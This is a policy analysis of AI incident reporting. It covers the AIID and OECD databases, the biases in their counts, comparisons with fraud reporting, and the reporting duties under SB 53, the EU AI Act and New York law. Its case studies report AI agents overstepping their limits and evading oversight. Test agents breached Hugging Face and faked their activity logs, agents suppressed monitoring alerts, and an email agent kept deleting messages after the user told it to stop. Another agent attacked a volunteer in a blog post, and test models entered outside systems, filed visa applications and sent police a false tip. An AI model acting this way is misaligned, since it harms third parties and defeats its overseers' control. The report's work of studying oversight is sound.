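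For the same reasons, a tenfold rise in reports doesn't mean flying became ten times as dangerous. Immunity probably also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot who drifts off course has more reason to want a receipt if a controller may have noticed, so mistakes that others noticed are probably overrepresented. Someone with a recent violation has less to gain from reporting, because the waiver won't apply.

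The FAA's own records of near collisions have a similar weakness. *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says the records are of limited use as an indicator of safety because much of the data is subjective and only reported incidents are known.

### Encouraging victims and protecting people at fault

| Change | Who might report more or less | Effect on reporting | Main doubt |
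|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds in Britain | Fraud victims | Unclear | No measure of willingness before the rule |
| Longer trip in Chicago | People with a complaint about the police | 8.6% lower chance of signing for each extra 3.6 miles | Complainants' home addresses unknown |
| #MeToo | Victims of sexual crimes | About 10% more reports | Countries with strong movements may have differed in other ways |
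| Immunity in aviation | Pilots and others who may have broken a rule | Unknown | No comparison without immunity |

A few extra miles of travel had about as large an effect as one of the most prominent social movements in decades. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since everyone in the Chicago study had already started a complaint, but they suggest that practical obstacles deserve as much attention as awareness campaigns.

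Refunds, easier filing and publicity can only bring in reports from people who know something went wrong. Passengers rarely know that their plane flew at the wrong altitude, but the pilot may. Sometimes only the person at fault can report a near miss or hidden error, which is part of the case for the safe harbours some have proposed for AI developers. However, the aviation waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, and a company may worry more about lawsuits or losing customers.

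The British rule also affects banks, which may be partly at fault for letting a scam payment through. A bank that accepts a claim has to help pay the refund, and it also decides whether the claim counts as a scam or as a dispute with a seller. Refunds may therefore encourage victims to report while giving banks a reason to record fewer scams.

When any of these changes succeeds, new figures become hard to compare with old ones. Someone who read only the police totals after #MeToo would have thought sexual crime had risen sharply. If Chicago had dropped its signature requirement, the number of investigations would have jumped even if officers' behavior had not changed.

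Some of these breaks are easier to spot than others. The Chicago office moved on a known day, and #MeToo began suddenly, so an analyst can treat the years before and after each separately. The British refund rule is harder to handle. It has a start date, but according to Frontier Economics three-quarters of consumers hadn't heard of it three months later. If awareness spreads slowly, willingness to claim may rise a little every year, which would look the same as a steady increase in fraud.

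## AI incident databases built from news and volunteers

Fraud totals come mainly from what victims and banks tell agencies or pollsters. The two main public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on journalism, so a harm usually enters them only after a journalist has reported it.

### How the two databases work

In late 2018, Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of AI failures. Volunteers send mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and the editors decide which describe a distinct incident.

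When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in mid-2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they come across in their ordinary reading, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find coverage in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people happen to read.

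The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) tracks news coverage without volunteers. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

That is more than six times as many incidents as the AIID had. Part of the difference is real, because software can process far more news than volunteers can. *Whose Risks Count?* merged both databases with AIAAIC, a third public collection, after removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had done no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents in September 2026, and 6,129 of them came from the OECD monitor alone. But the monitor's total is also higher because of how it counts.

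### One event, several entries

The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may treat them as separate events.

Suppose a family sues a chatbot company on 1 March over a death. Newspapers cover the lawsuit for two days, the company responds on 9 March, and a judge makes a first ruling on 20 May. The monitor could list these events as three incidents, although only one person died.

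*Whose Risks Count?* found that the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents with both dates on record. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days.

The monitor also records some trend stories as incidents. For example, its filters may accept an article about the general danger of teenagers confiding in chatbots, even though it describes no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed the general stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

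The AIID had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but six of them described individual people. It held more actual cases on this topic than the larger database, although the team had filtered the two differently.

Even with human editors, the AIID sometimes groups many events under one heading, so an entry may stand for one victim or for thousands. The 12 entries for 2025 implied somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

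*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes AIID counts as a floor, meaning the true number of incidents must be higher. Mengesha and colleagues likewise think a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, even if it counts some incidents twice. This seems right for harmful chatbot conversations, which they put at about 4 million in 2025. It would be wrong for deaths, because the 77 OECD entries cover only three cases.

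### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, and make a record of it that survives. The record then has to reach someone who discloses it, the database has to capture the report, and the report has to fall within the database's scope.

Losses at these stages multiply. If half the cases of one kind of harm got through each stage, only one in 64 would reach the database. If 80 percent of the cases of another kind got through each stage, about 26 percent would reach it. The second harm would look about 17 times as common as the first, even if both happened equally often.

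Fraud victims may not notice a loss, but it appears on their bank statements. Some AI harms are invisible to every individual they affect. If a credit-scoring model lowers the scores of everyone in certain postcodes, only someone who can compare thousands of decisions will see the pattern.

Attribution is the greatest disadvantage of AI incident reporting compared with fraud reporting, because a fraud victim doesn't need to know how the scam worked. If a cloned voice persuades a man to send $5,000 and he never suspects AI, he can still report the scam to the FTC. The FTC's total will include his loss, but no AI incident database will record it.

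Wrongful arrests have the same problem. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten cases up to 2024 in which US police arrested the wrong person because of a faulty face-recognition match. Those cases had reached the courts or the press. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face-recognition searches between 2018 and early 2023. State and local police run most searches but keep no overall count. Some people may have been arrested without learning that police had used face recognition to identify them.

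Even a story that mentions AI may not identify whose AI it was. *Whose Risks Count?* classed 3,828 of its 9,001 incidents as malicious use, such as scams and disinformation. In 1,706 of these, the records named neither the system's supplier nor its deployer.

AI incidents are sometimes better recorded than fraud. A chatbot conversation automatically produces a transcript, which a scam phone call usually doesn't. Other AI systems leave much less for an outsider to find. For example, a lender may replace a biased credit model before anyone has examined it.

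Fraud victims may come forward in the hope of a refund, but the companies that best understand AI failures have a reason to keep quiet. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. He concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability. A frank account of an AI system's failure would help engineers fix it, but it would also help anyone suing the company, and a court could order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

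**Capture.** The FTC counts the three-millionth fraud report of the year just as it counts the first, but newspapers lose interest in familiar stories. A harm could therefore become much more common while the number of database entries stays flat. A volunteer or a news platform also has to find the story, which is less likely if it isn't in English.

Deciding what counts is probably no worse a problem for AI incidents than for fraud, since fraud surveys also disagree widely about it. But McGregor says the AIID still constantly refines its criteria for accepting incidents, so a rise or fall in its count could come partly from changes in those criteria.

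### Which harms surface

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, especially when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain publicly. In one such case, in November 2024, a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework and it told the student to die. The researchers think databases are moderately likely to include cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court, and least likely to include harms that build up slowly or that affect many people slightly in places with little press attention.

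This ranking comes from reasoning about the six stages and is hard to test, because nobody has a list of the missing incidents. It also has exceptions. In the same month as the Gemini case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The databases included this case even though the harm was economic, diffuse and outside the English-speaking world. It probably helped that the victims were news organisations.

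Incidents that affect children show the expected pattern more clearly. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 such incidents for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141, and the AIID only 47, or less than 4 percent.

About a third of the 1,331 incidents involved the sexualised depiction of children or their sexual exploitation. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, or 6 percent. Jiao and colleagues warn that these proportions describe what gets into the news. The proportions don't show that dependence on AI is rarer, because dependence builds up in private and seldom produces an event anyone would report.

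Two of their cases show the difference. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The images spread through messaging groups, so many people soon knew what had happened. In the other, a 14-year-old became attached to a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. The attachment became news only because he died. If he had lived, it would probably not have been recorded in any database.

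### Deepfake scams in 2025, source by source

Deepfake scams, which use AI-generated video, images or voices to imitate real people, are a useful test because both fraud researchers and AI researchers count them. McGregor notes that *The Guardian* relied on the AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The number of AIID entries is a poor measure of that scale.

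Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for online investment scams that used deepfakes and cost US residents money. The model found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. It estimated that the 21 entries described between 23 and 970,166 victims.

The FBI's IC3 received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud for 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI. In Gallup's survey, victims linked 12 percent of scams to AI. Applying that share to the 15.1 million adults who lost money gives about 1.8 million people, far more than the IC3 count.

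| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 21 entries | Investment scams using deepfakes, mostly from news; an entry may cover one victim or many |
| IC3 | About 4,400 complaints | Investment fraud complaints that mention AI |
| IC3 | About 62,000 complaints | Cryptocurrency investment fraud, whether or not the victim mentioned AI |
| Gallup | About 1.8 million victims | Scams of every kind that victims thought involved AI or a deepfake |

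These figures have different scopes, so dividing one by another does not give a reporting rate. The AIID and IC3 figures cover investment scams, while Gallup's covers everything from fake shops to people posing as relatives in trouble. The AIID search was for deepfakes, but a complaint to IC3 can mention any use of AI. Losses in the 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI totaled $632 million and averaged about $144,000 each, while the median loss in Gallup's survey was $500.

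The 1.8 million figure is also rough. Gallup's 12 percent covers only each household's costliest scam, and the share among all scams may differ. Victims may have failed to recognize a convincing deepfake or blamed AI for a scam that didn't use it.

Even so, differences in scope are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 21 entries and 1.8 million people. Most deepfake scams are presumably too small and too familiar to make the news.

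### Should the complaints be multiplied by 20?

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate the true number of victims. They started with the 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a type of scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. They multiplied this number by about 20, because Anderson's surveys had found that only 4.8 percent of consumer fraud victims complained to government or a Better Business Bureau. This gave an estimate of 1.24 million victims of deepfake-enabled investment scams in 2025.

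The multiplier is probably much too high. Anderson's surveys covered everyday consumer frauds, but the cryptocurrency complaints had an average loss of about $117,000, and victims report larger losses more often. Gallup's 20 percent federal reporting rate for losses of $2,000 or more implies a multiplier of 5, or about 310,000 victims.

Five is a rough guess. IC3 is one of the federal bodies covered by Gallup's 20 percent, so the rate of reporting to IC3 alone must be lower, and the multiplier higher. On the other hand, someone who lost $117,000 is probably more likely to report it than someone who lost $2,000.

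The size of the losses also makes a multiplier of 5 easier to believe than one of 20. If all 1.24 million victims had lost as much on average as those who complained, their losses would come to about $146 billion, more than twice Gallup's total for scams of every kind. With 310,000 victims, the figure would be about $36 billion, still more than half of Gallup's total. Neither calculation is decisive, because victims who stay silent have probably lost less on average.

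The choice of starting figure makes an even bigger difference than the multiplier:

| Complaints to IC3 | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 that mention AI | 22,000 | 88,000 |
| 62,000 about cryptocurrency investment fraud | 310,000 | 1,240,000 |

Changing the multiplier from 5 to 20 makes the estimate four times as large. Starting from all the cryptocurrency complaints instead of only those that mention AI makes it 14 times as large. Counting only the complaints that mention AI leaves out everyone who didn't notice or mention a deepfake, while counting all of them assumes that scammers used one in every case. For this harm, uncertainty about whether AI played a part affects the estimate more than uncertainty about how many victims complain.

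Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as low. They note that Anderson's surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and say that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes.

### Looking beyond the news

Researchers can also find incidents without relying on the press by searching where users complain to one another. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

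A cheap language model cut the posts to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model then read each one with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and after removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 separate incidents. In one, which accounted for 112 posts, an AI agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

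Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AIID held only a small fraction of these incidents. They think the press does not cover most of them because they are technical and nobody dies. Some would probably not have qualified for the database anyway, since many did little or no harm.

Not all of the 698 incidents are proven cases of scheming. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, and the study includes behaviour that was only disobedient or only secretive. It is also hard to tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or misunderstood it. Only one incident scored 8. In that case, an AI agent offered code to a widely used software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking the volunteer by name.

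Many X users work in technology, so posts there probably overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent medical or school systems. Professionals may be unable to share what they saw at work, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't say how much of the rise came from worse behaviour, wider use of agents, or a greater readiness to post.

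*Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds an index of incidents from the AIID, 173 lawsuits over generative AI filed between 2023 and 2025, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish themselves, such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned. In 2025 the index was 3.8 times its 2023 level. It would have been 5.9 times that level without the AIID, and 2.5 times without OpenAI's figures. So even the apparent growth rate of AI incidents depends heavily on which records an analyst includes.

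Companies' reports to their investors rarely mention specific AI incidents, even though US law makes listed companies disclose important risks and punishes false statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent. For half of the incidents, they had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in their next regular filing.

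The gaps match the companies' interests. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as a crash involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The omissions may be legal, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot reply makes little difference to a firm the size of Google's parent company.

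The study started from incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many others the companies know about. They may know of a great many. McGregor points out that many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, without calling them incidents.

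## Incident reports that AI developers must file

AI companies know about failures that never reach the press, so the EU and several American states have passed laws requiring developers to report the worst ones. Unlike a fraud victim, a developer has no lost money to recover and may be reporting its own mistake.

### What a developer gains and loses by reporting

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the risks. In July, about 700 AI agents that it was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, published a report in August and let outside researchers investigate. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

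The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October admission that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

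They could also draw the opposite lesson, because the complaint accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but told the public about only 27. But the central accusation in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) is that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, which could have led to a lawsuit however the facts came out. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

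Reporting can hurt developers in other ways too. John Lindsay of OpenAI told California legislators in August that the company had halted the tests involved, at "no small expense" to its research (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, hearing transcript, 2026). Bad news may also put off customers and investors. Anthropic disclosed several incidents in October 2026, the month it filed to sell shares to the public.

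However, a company that reports early can give its own account before a victim or journalist does, and may earn some goodwill. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called the companies' voluntary disclosures "incredibly helpful".

A company that is alone in disclosing incidents can look more dangerous than rivals that keep quiet, and requiring every developer to report reduces that disadvantage. This may be one reason OpenAI asked for a tougher version of SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

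A company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever

**chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it < cost of disclosing**

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. The company would expect to save money by staying silent if the chance of discovery were below 20 percent, so it would mostly report incidents that outsiders were likely to find anyway.

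Fines for failing to report hardly change this calculation. The law firm O'Melveny puts SB 53's maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. Adding $1 million to the cost of being caught lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

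Real companies have other motives for reporting incidents, including their own staff's concerns about safety. Anthropic, for example, reported the visa applications even though outsiders would probably never have traced them to the company.

### The duties in December 2026

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Probably little effect before 2 December 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 |
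| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier AI developers |
| What counts | "Serious incidents" | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
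| Who sees the report | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What the authorities publish | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports | An annual summary without company names | An annual report |

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring. Because of the EU's postponement, developers will probably file few reports under it before December 2027.

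SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

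A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category can cover an event that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face breach arguably came closest to that category. Mission Local reports that the agents, which were being tested on hacking rather than deception, faked parts of their own activity logs. But state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. It would also be hard to show that it materially raised the risk of 50 casualties.

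Most of SB 53 applies only to large developers, but smaller ones must also report incidents if their models pass the computing threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought at the time that only a few models did. The California Legislature encouraged developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but did not require it, which leaves a gap. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that a "non frontier model" had played a part in one of the company's incidents.

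SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the attorney general, who can sue to enforce SB 53, can still receive them. The attorney general can also pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in these state laws. One of the laws, in Illinois, also takes effect in 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, three states will require reports of the same very rare events.

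The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is still unclear whether this definition covers the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

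This uncertainty gives developers some discretion. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident called "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have judged it less serious.

OpenAI notified the EU, but the AI Office judged its disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers Anthropic and that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these cases.

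On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for California to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. These proposals do not change what developers must report now. Whether they are adopted depends largely on the next governor and the legislature, because Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

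### Federal demands without a federal duty

In October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report any incident involving their models without delay and to put the harm right quickly. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials.

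At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report AI breakouts. The task force's demand therefore seems to rely on political pressure, though this pressure can be strong for companies that sell to the government or want its goodwill.

Three federal agencies have also published voluntary guidance. NIST sets technical standards, while the NSA and CISA work on national security and cybersecurity. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, including monitoring agents, keeping evidence, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

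The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

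This definition is far broader than California's and would probably cover the visa applications. So American developers must report only a few extreme events, and the guidance that covers most of what went wrong in 2026 is voluntary.

The federal definitions could still shape later rules. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard instead of its own standard. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and evidence collection among areas for future work.

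### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Did a duty to report apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own tests | OpenAI | Not in California; disputed in the EU, where OpenAI notified the authorities |
| Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | None that clearly applied |
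| Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, by searching old test logs | Anthropic | Not in California; unclear in the EU |
| Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic, about two months later | Anthropic | None that clearly applied |

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. The victim was a technology company that could spot an unusual attack, but a small business might have missed it or blamed an ordinary criminal.

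The disclosure then led to others. Guru said that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs because of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic might never have done so if OpenAI had not disclosed the breach. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organisations. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a mistake had left it on.

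A company can't report incidents it hasn't found, and the reporting deadline usually starts only when it finds one. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay the police complained about came before detection, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would have saved only a few days.

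Deadlines would matter more when a company already knows about an incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

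California's complaint against OpenAI is a rare source on how many known incidents stay private. If OpenAI had disclosed 27 of just over 80 known incidents, it had made about a third of them public. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the two counts may use different definitions or cover different dates. The rate also excludes incidents that OpenAI never detected, so the public share of all its incidents could be lower.

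Even a detailed disclosure can leave out what a regulator most needs. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited its outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their findings can therefore help engineers understand the agents, but provide little evidence of whether OpenAI's managers ignored warnings.

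### Why zero reports under a high threshold says little

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked whether California's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services did not give a number. He said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold. He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents through public disclosures that the law did not require.

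An empty reporting portal would be weak evidence that AI systems are safe. Suppose a regulator thinks the industry is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1 percent chance each year of an event that meets the reporting threshold, or dangerous, with a 10 percent chance. Even if developers report every such event, a year without reports is 99 percent likely if the industry is fairly safe and 90 percent likely if it is dangerous. Such a year should therefore raise the regulator's estimate that the industry is fairly safe from 50 percent to only 52 percent.

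If developers detect and report only half of these events, the estimate rises to just 51 percent. Annual summaries that list no critical safety incidents would therefore be consistent with almost any view of the risk.

Less serious incidents are more informative because they happen more often. Suppose a fairly safe industry has 5 a year and a dangerous one has 50. If a third are reported to the state, it would expect about 2 reports a year from the safe industry and 17 from the dangerous one. The state could tell the two apart much sooner than it could from serious incidents, provided that their reporting rates were similar.

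One advantage of a high threshold is that every report is serious enough to warrant attention. But a state that requires reports only after 50 casualties will learn about the danger too late to prevent the first disaster.

### What GovAI wants to change

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. It points out that the public heard of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements.

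Two of its seven recommendations would widen the duty to report, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications happened during testing, before any customer was using the model for that purpose. Rules that focus on finished products can miss such events.

Every three months, large developers send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries cover what a company thinks could happen, so a regulator also needs reports of actual incidents.

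Near misses are worth including because they show which safeguards are failing before anyone is hurt. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment 40 times and a single firewall rule stops it each time. No outsider has been harmed, but one mistaken change to that rule could let the agent out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents.

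GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. If the law gave investigators access, a developer could not choose which weeks they examined. Other recommendations would make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Hugging Face could have warned OpenAI sooner if it had known whose agents were attacking. The recommendations would also specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic could search for past breaches only because it had kept its logs.

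Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures. Regulators would check that they had done so and make sure other companies heard the lessons. Finally, GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

### The case against wider duties

A broad reporting duty could bring in more reports than officials can check. If developers filed 1,000 near misses a month and each took half a working day to check, the work would require about 25 full-time staff. A single investigation can also be enormous. Lindsay said outside experts had helped OpenAI examine "billions of agent actions" after the Hugging Face breach.

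This objection is much stronger for near misses than for actual incidents. The 80 or so incidents in California's complaint would not overwhelm a state agency, even if several other developers had as many. Near misses could number in the thousands, especially if each company had to guess what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how incident information is sorted as one of the choices that will affect how well SB 53 works.

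Reports could also help attackers, because a useful report explains which safeguard failed and how, and someone could use that explanation to repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the weakness. Keeping reports out of public records reduces the danger, but government systems are vulnerable too. Bauer-Kahan mentioned at the hearing that a cyberattack had just forced a California city to shut down its technology, including its 911 systems.

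Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for the technical details later, or by letting the developer keep them for an inspector to read. Either choice would make it harder to warn other companies quickly.

The most difficult objection concerns legal exposure, which already discourages companies from sharing their incident records. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when. A company that fears a lawsuit can comply with a reporting law and still have its lawyers remove everything useful from its reports.

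IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith.

It is unclear how much such protection would encourage reporting. It might cover only the granting agency's own penalties, as the immunity for American pilots does. A promise from California's emergency agency would not bind federal prosecutors or the EU.

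Stronger protection could excuse negligence. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If reporting an incident promptly gave a company immunity for the whole incident, a company that had ignored repeated warnings could escape responsibility. Companies might then spend less on preventing incidents.

Excluding negligent companies from the safe harbour would weaken the incentive to report. After most incidents, someone can find an earlier warning that the company should have taken more seriously. A developer would not know whether a court would later find it negligent, so it might still stay silent.

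A narrower option is to stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them bring a case with evidence from elsewhere. This would have given OpenAI little protection over the Hugging Face breach, because the victim had its own records. It would protect a developer much more in an incident like the visa applications, where almost all the evidence comes from the company. The public would also give up less there, since without the company's report there would probably be no case to bring.

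## What a regulator can infer from the reports it gets

A regulator that persuades companies to report more will still see only some of the incidents. It can draw a few conclusions almost entirely from the reports, but others depend on facts it can't get from them. The table lists the conclusions from safest to weakest.

| Conclusion | What the regulator needs besides the reports |
|---|---|
| This kind of harm happens | Proof that one report is true |
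| At least this many incidents happened | A way to remove duplicates and false reports |
| The true number lies in this range | A lowest and highest plausible reporting rate |
| Incidents are rising or falling | The change in the reporting rate |
| One firm has more incidents than another | The difference between the firms' reporting rates |
| The product does this much harm per use | The reporting rate and the exposure |

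### Existence and minimum counts

A single verified report proves that a kind of harm can happen. Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications, for example, showed that a model under test could reach a live government website. Officials didn't need to know how common such events are before checking their own forms.

A regulator can infer much less from an absence of reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID with the collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID had no self-driving incidents in 54 percent of months, while the DMV received at least one collision report every month.

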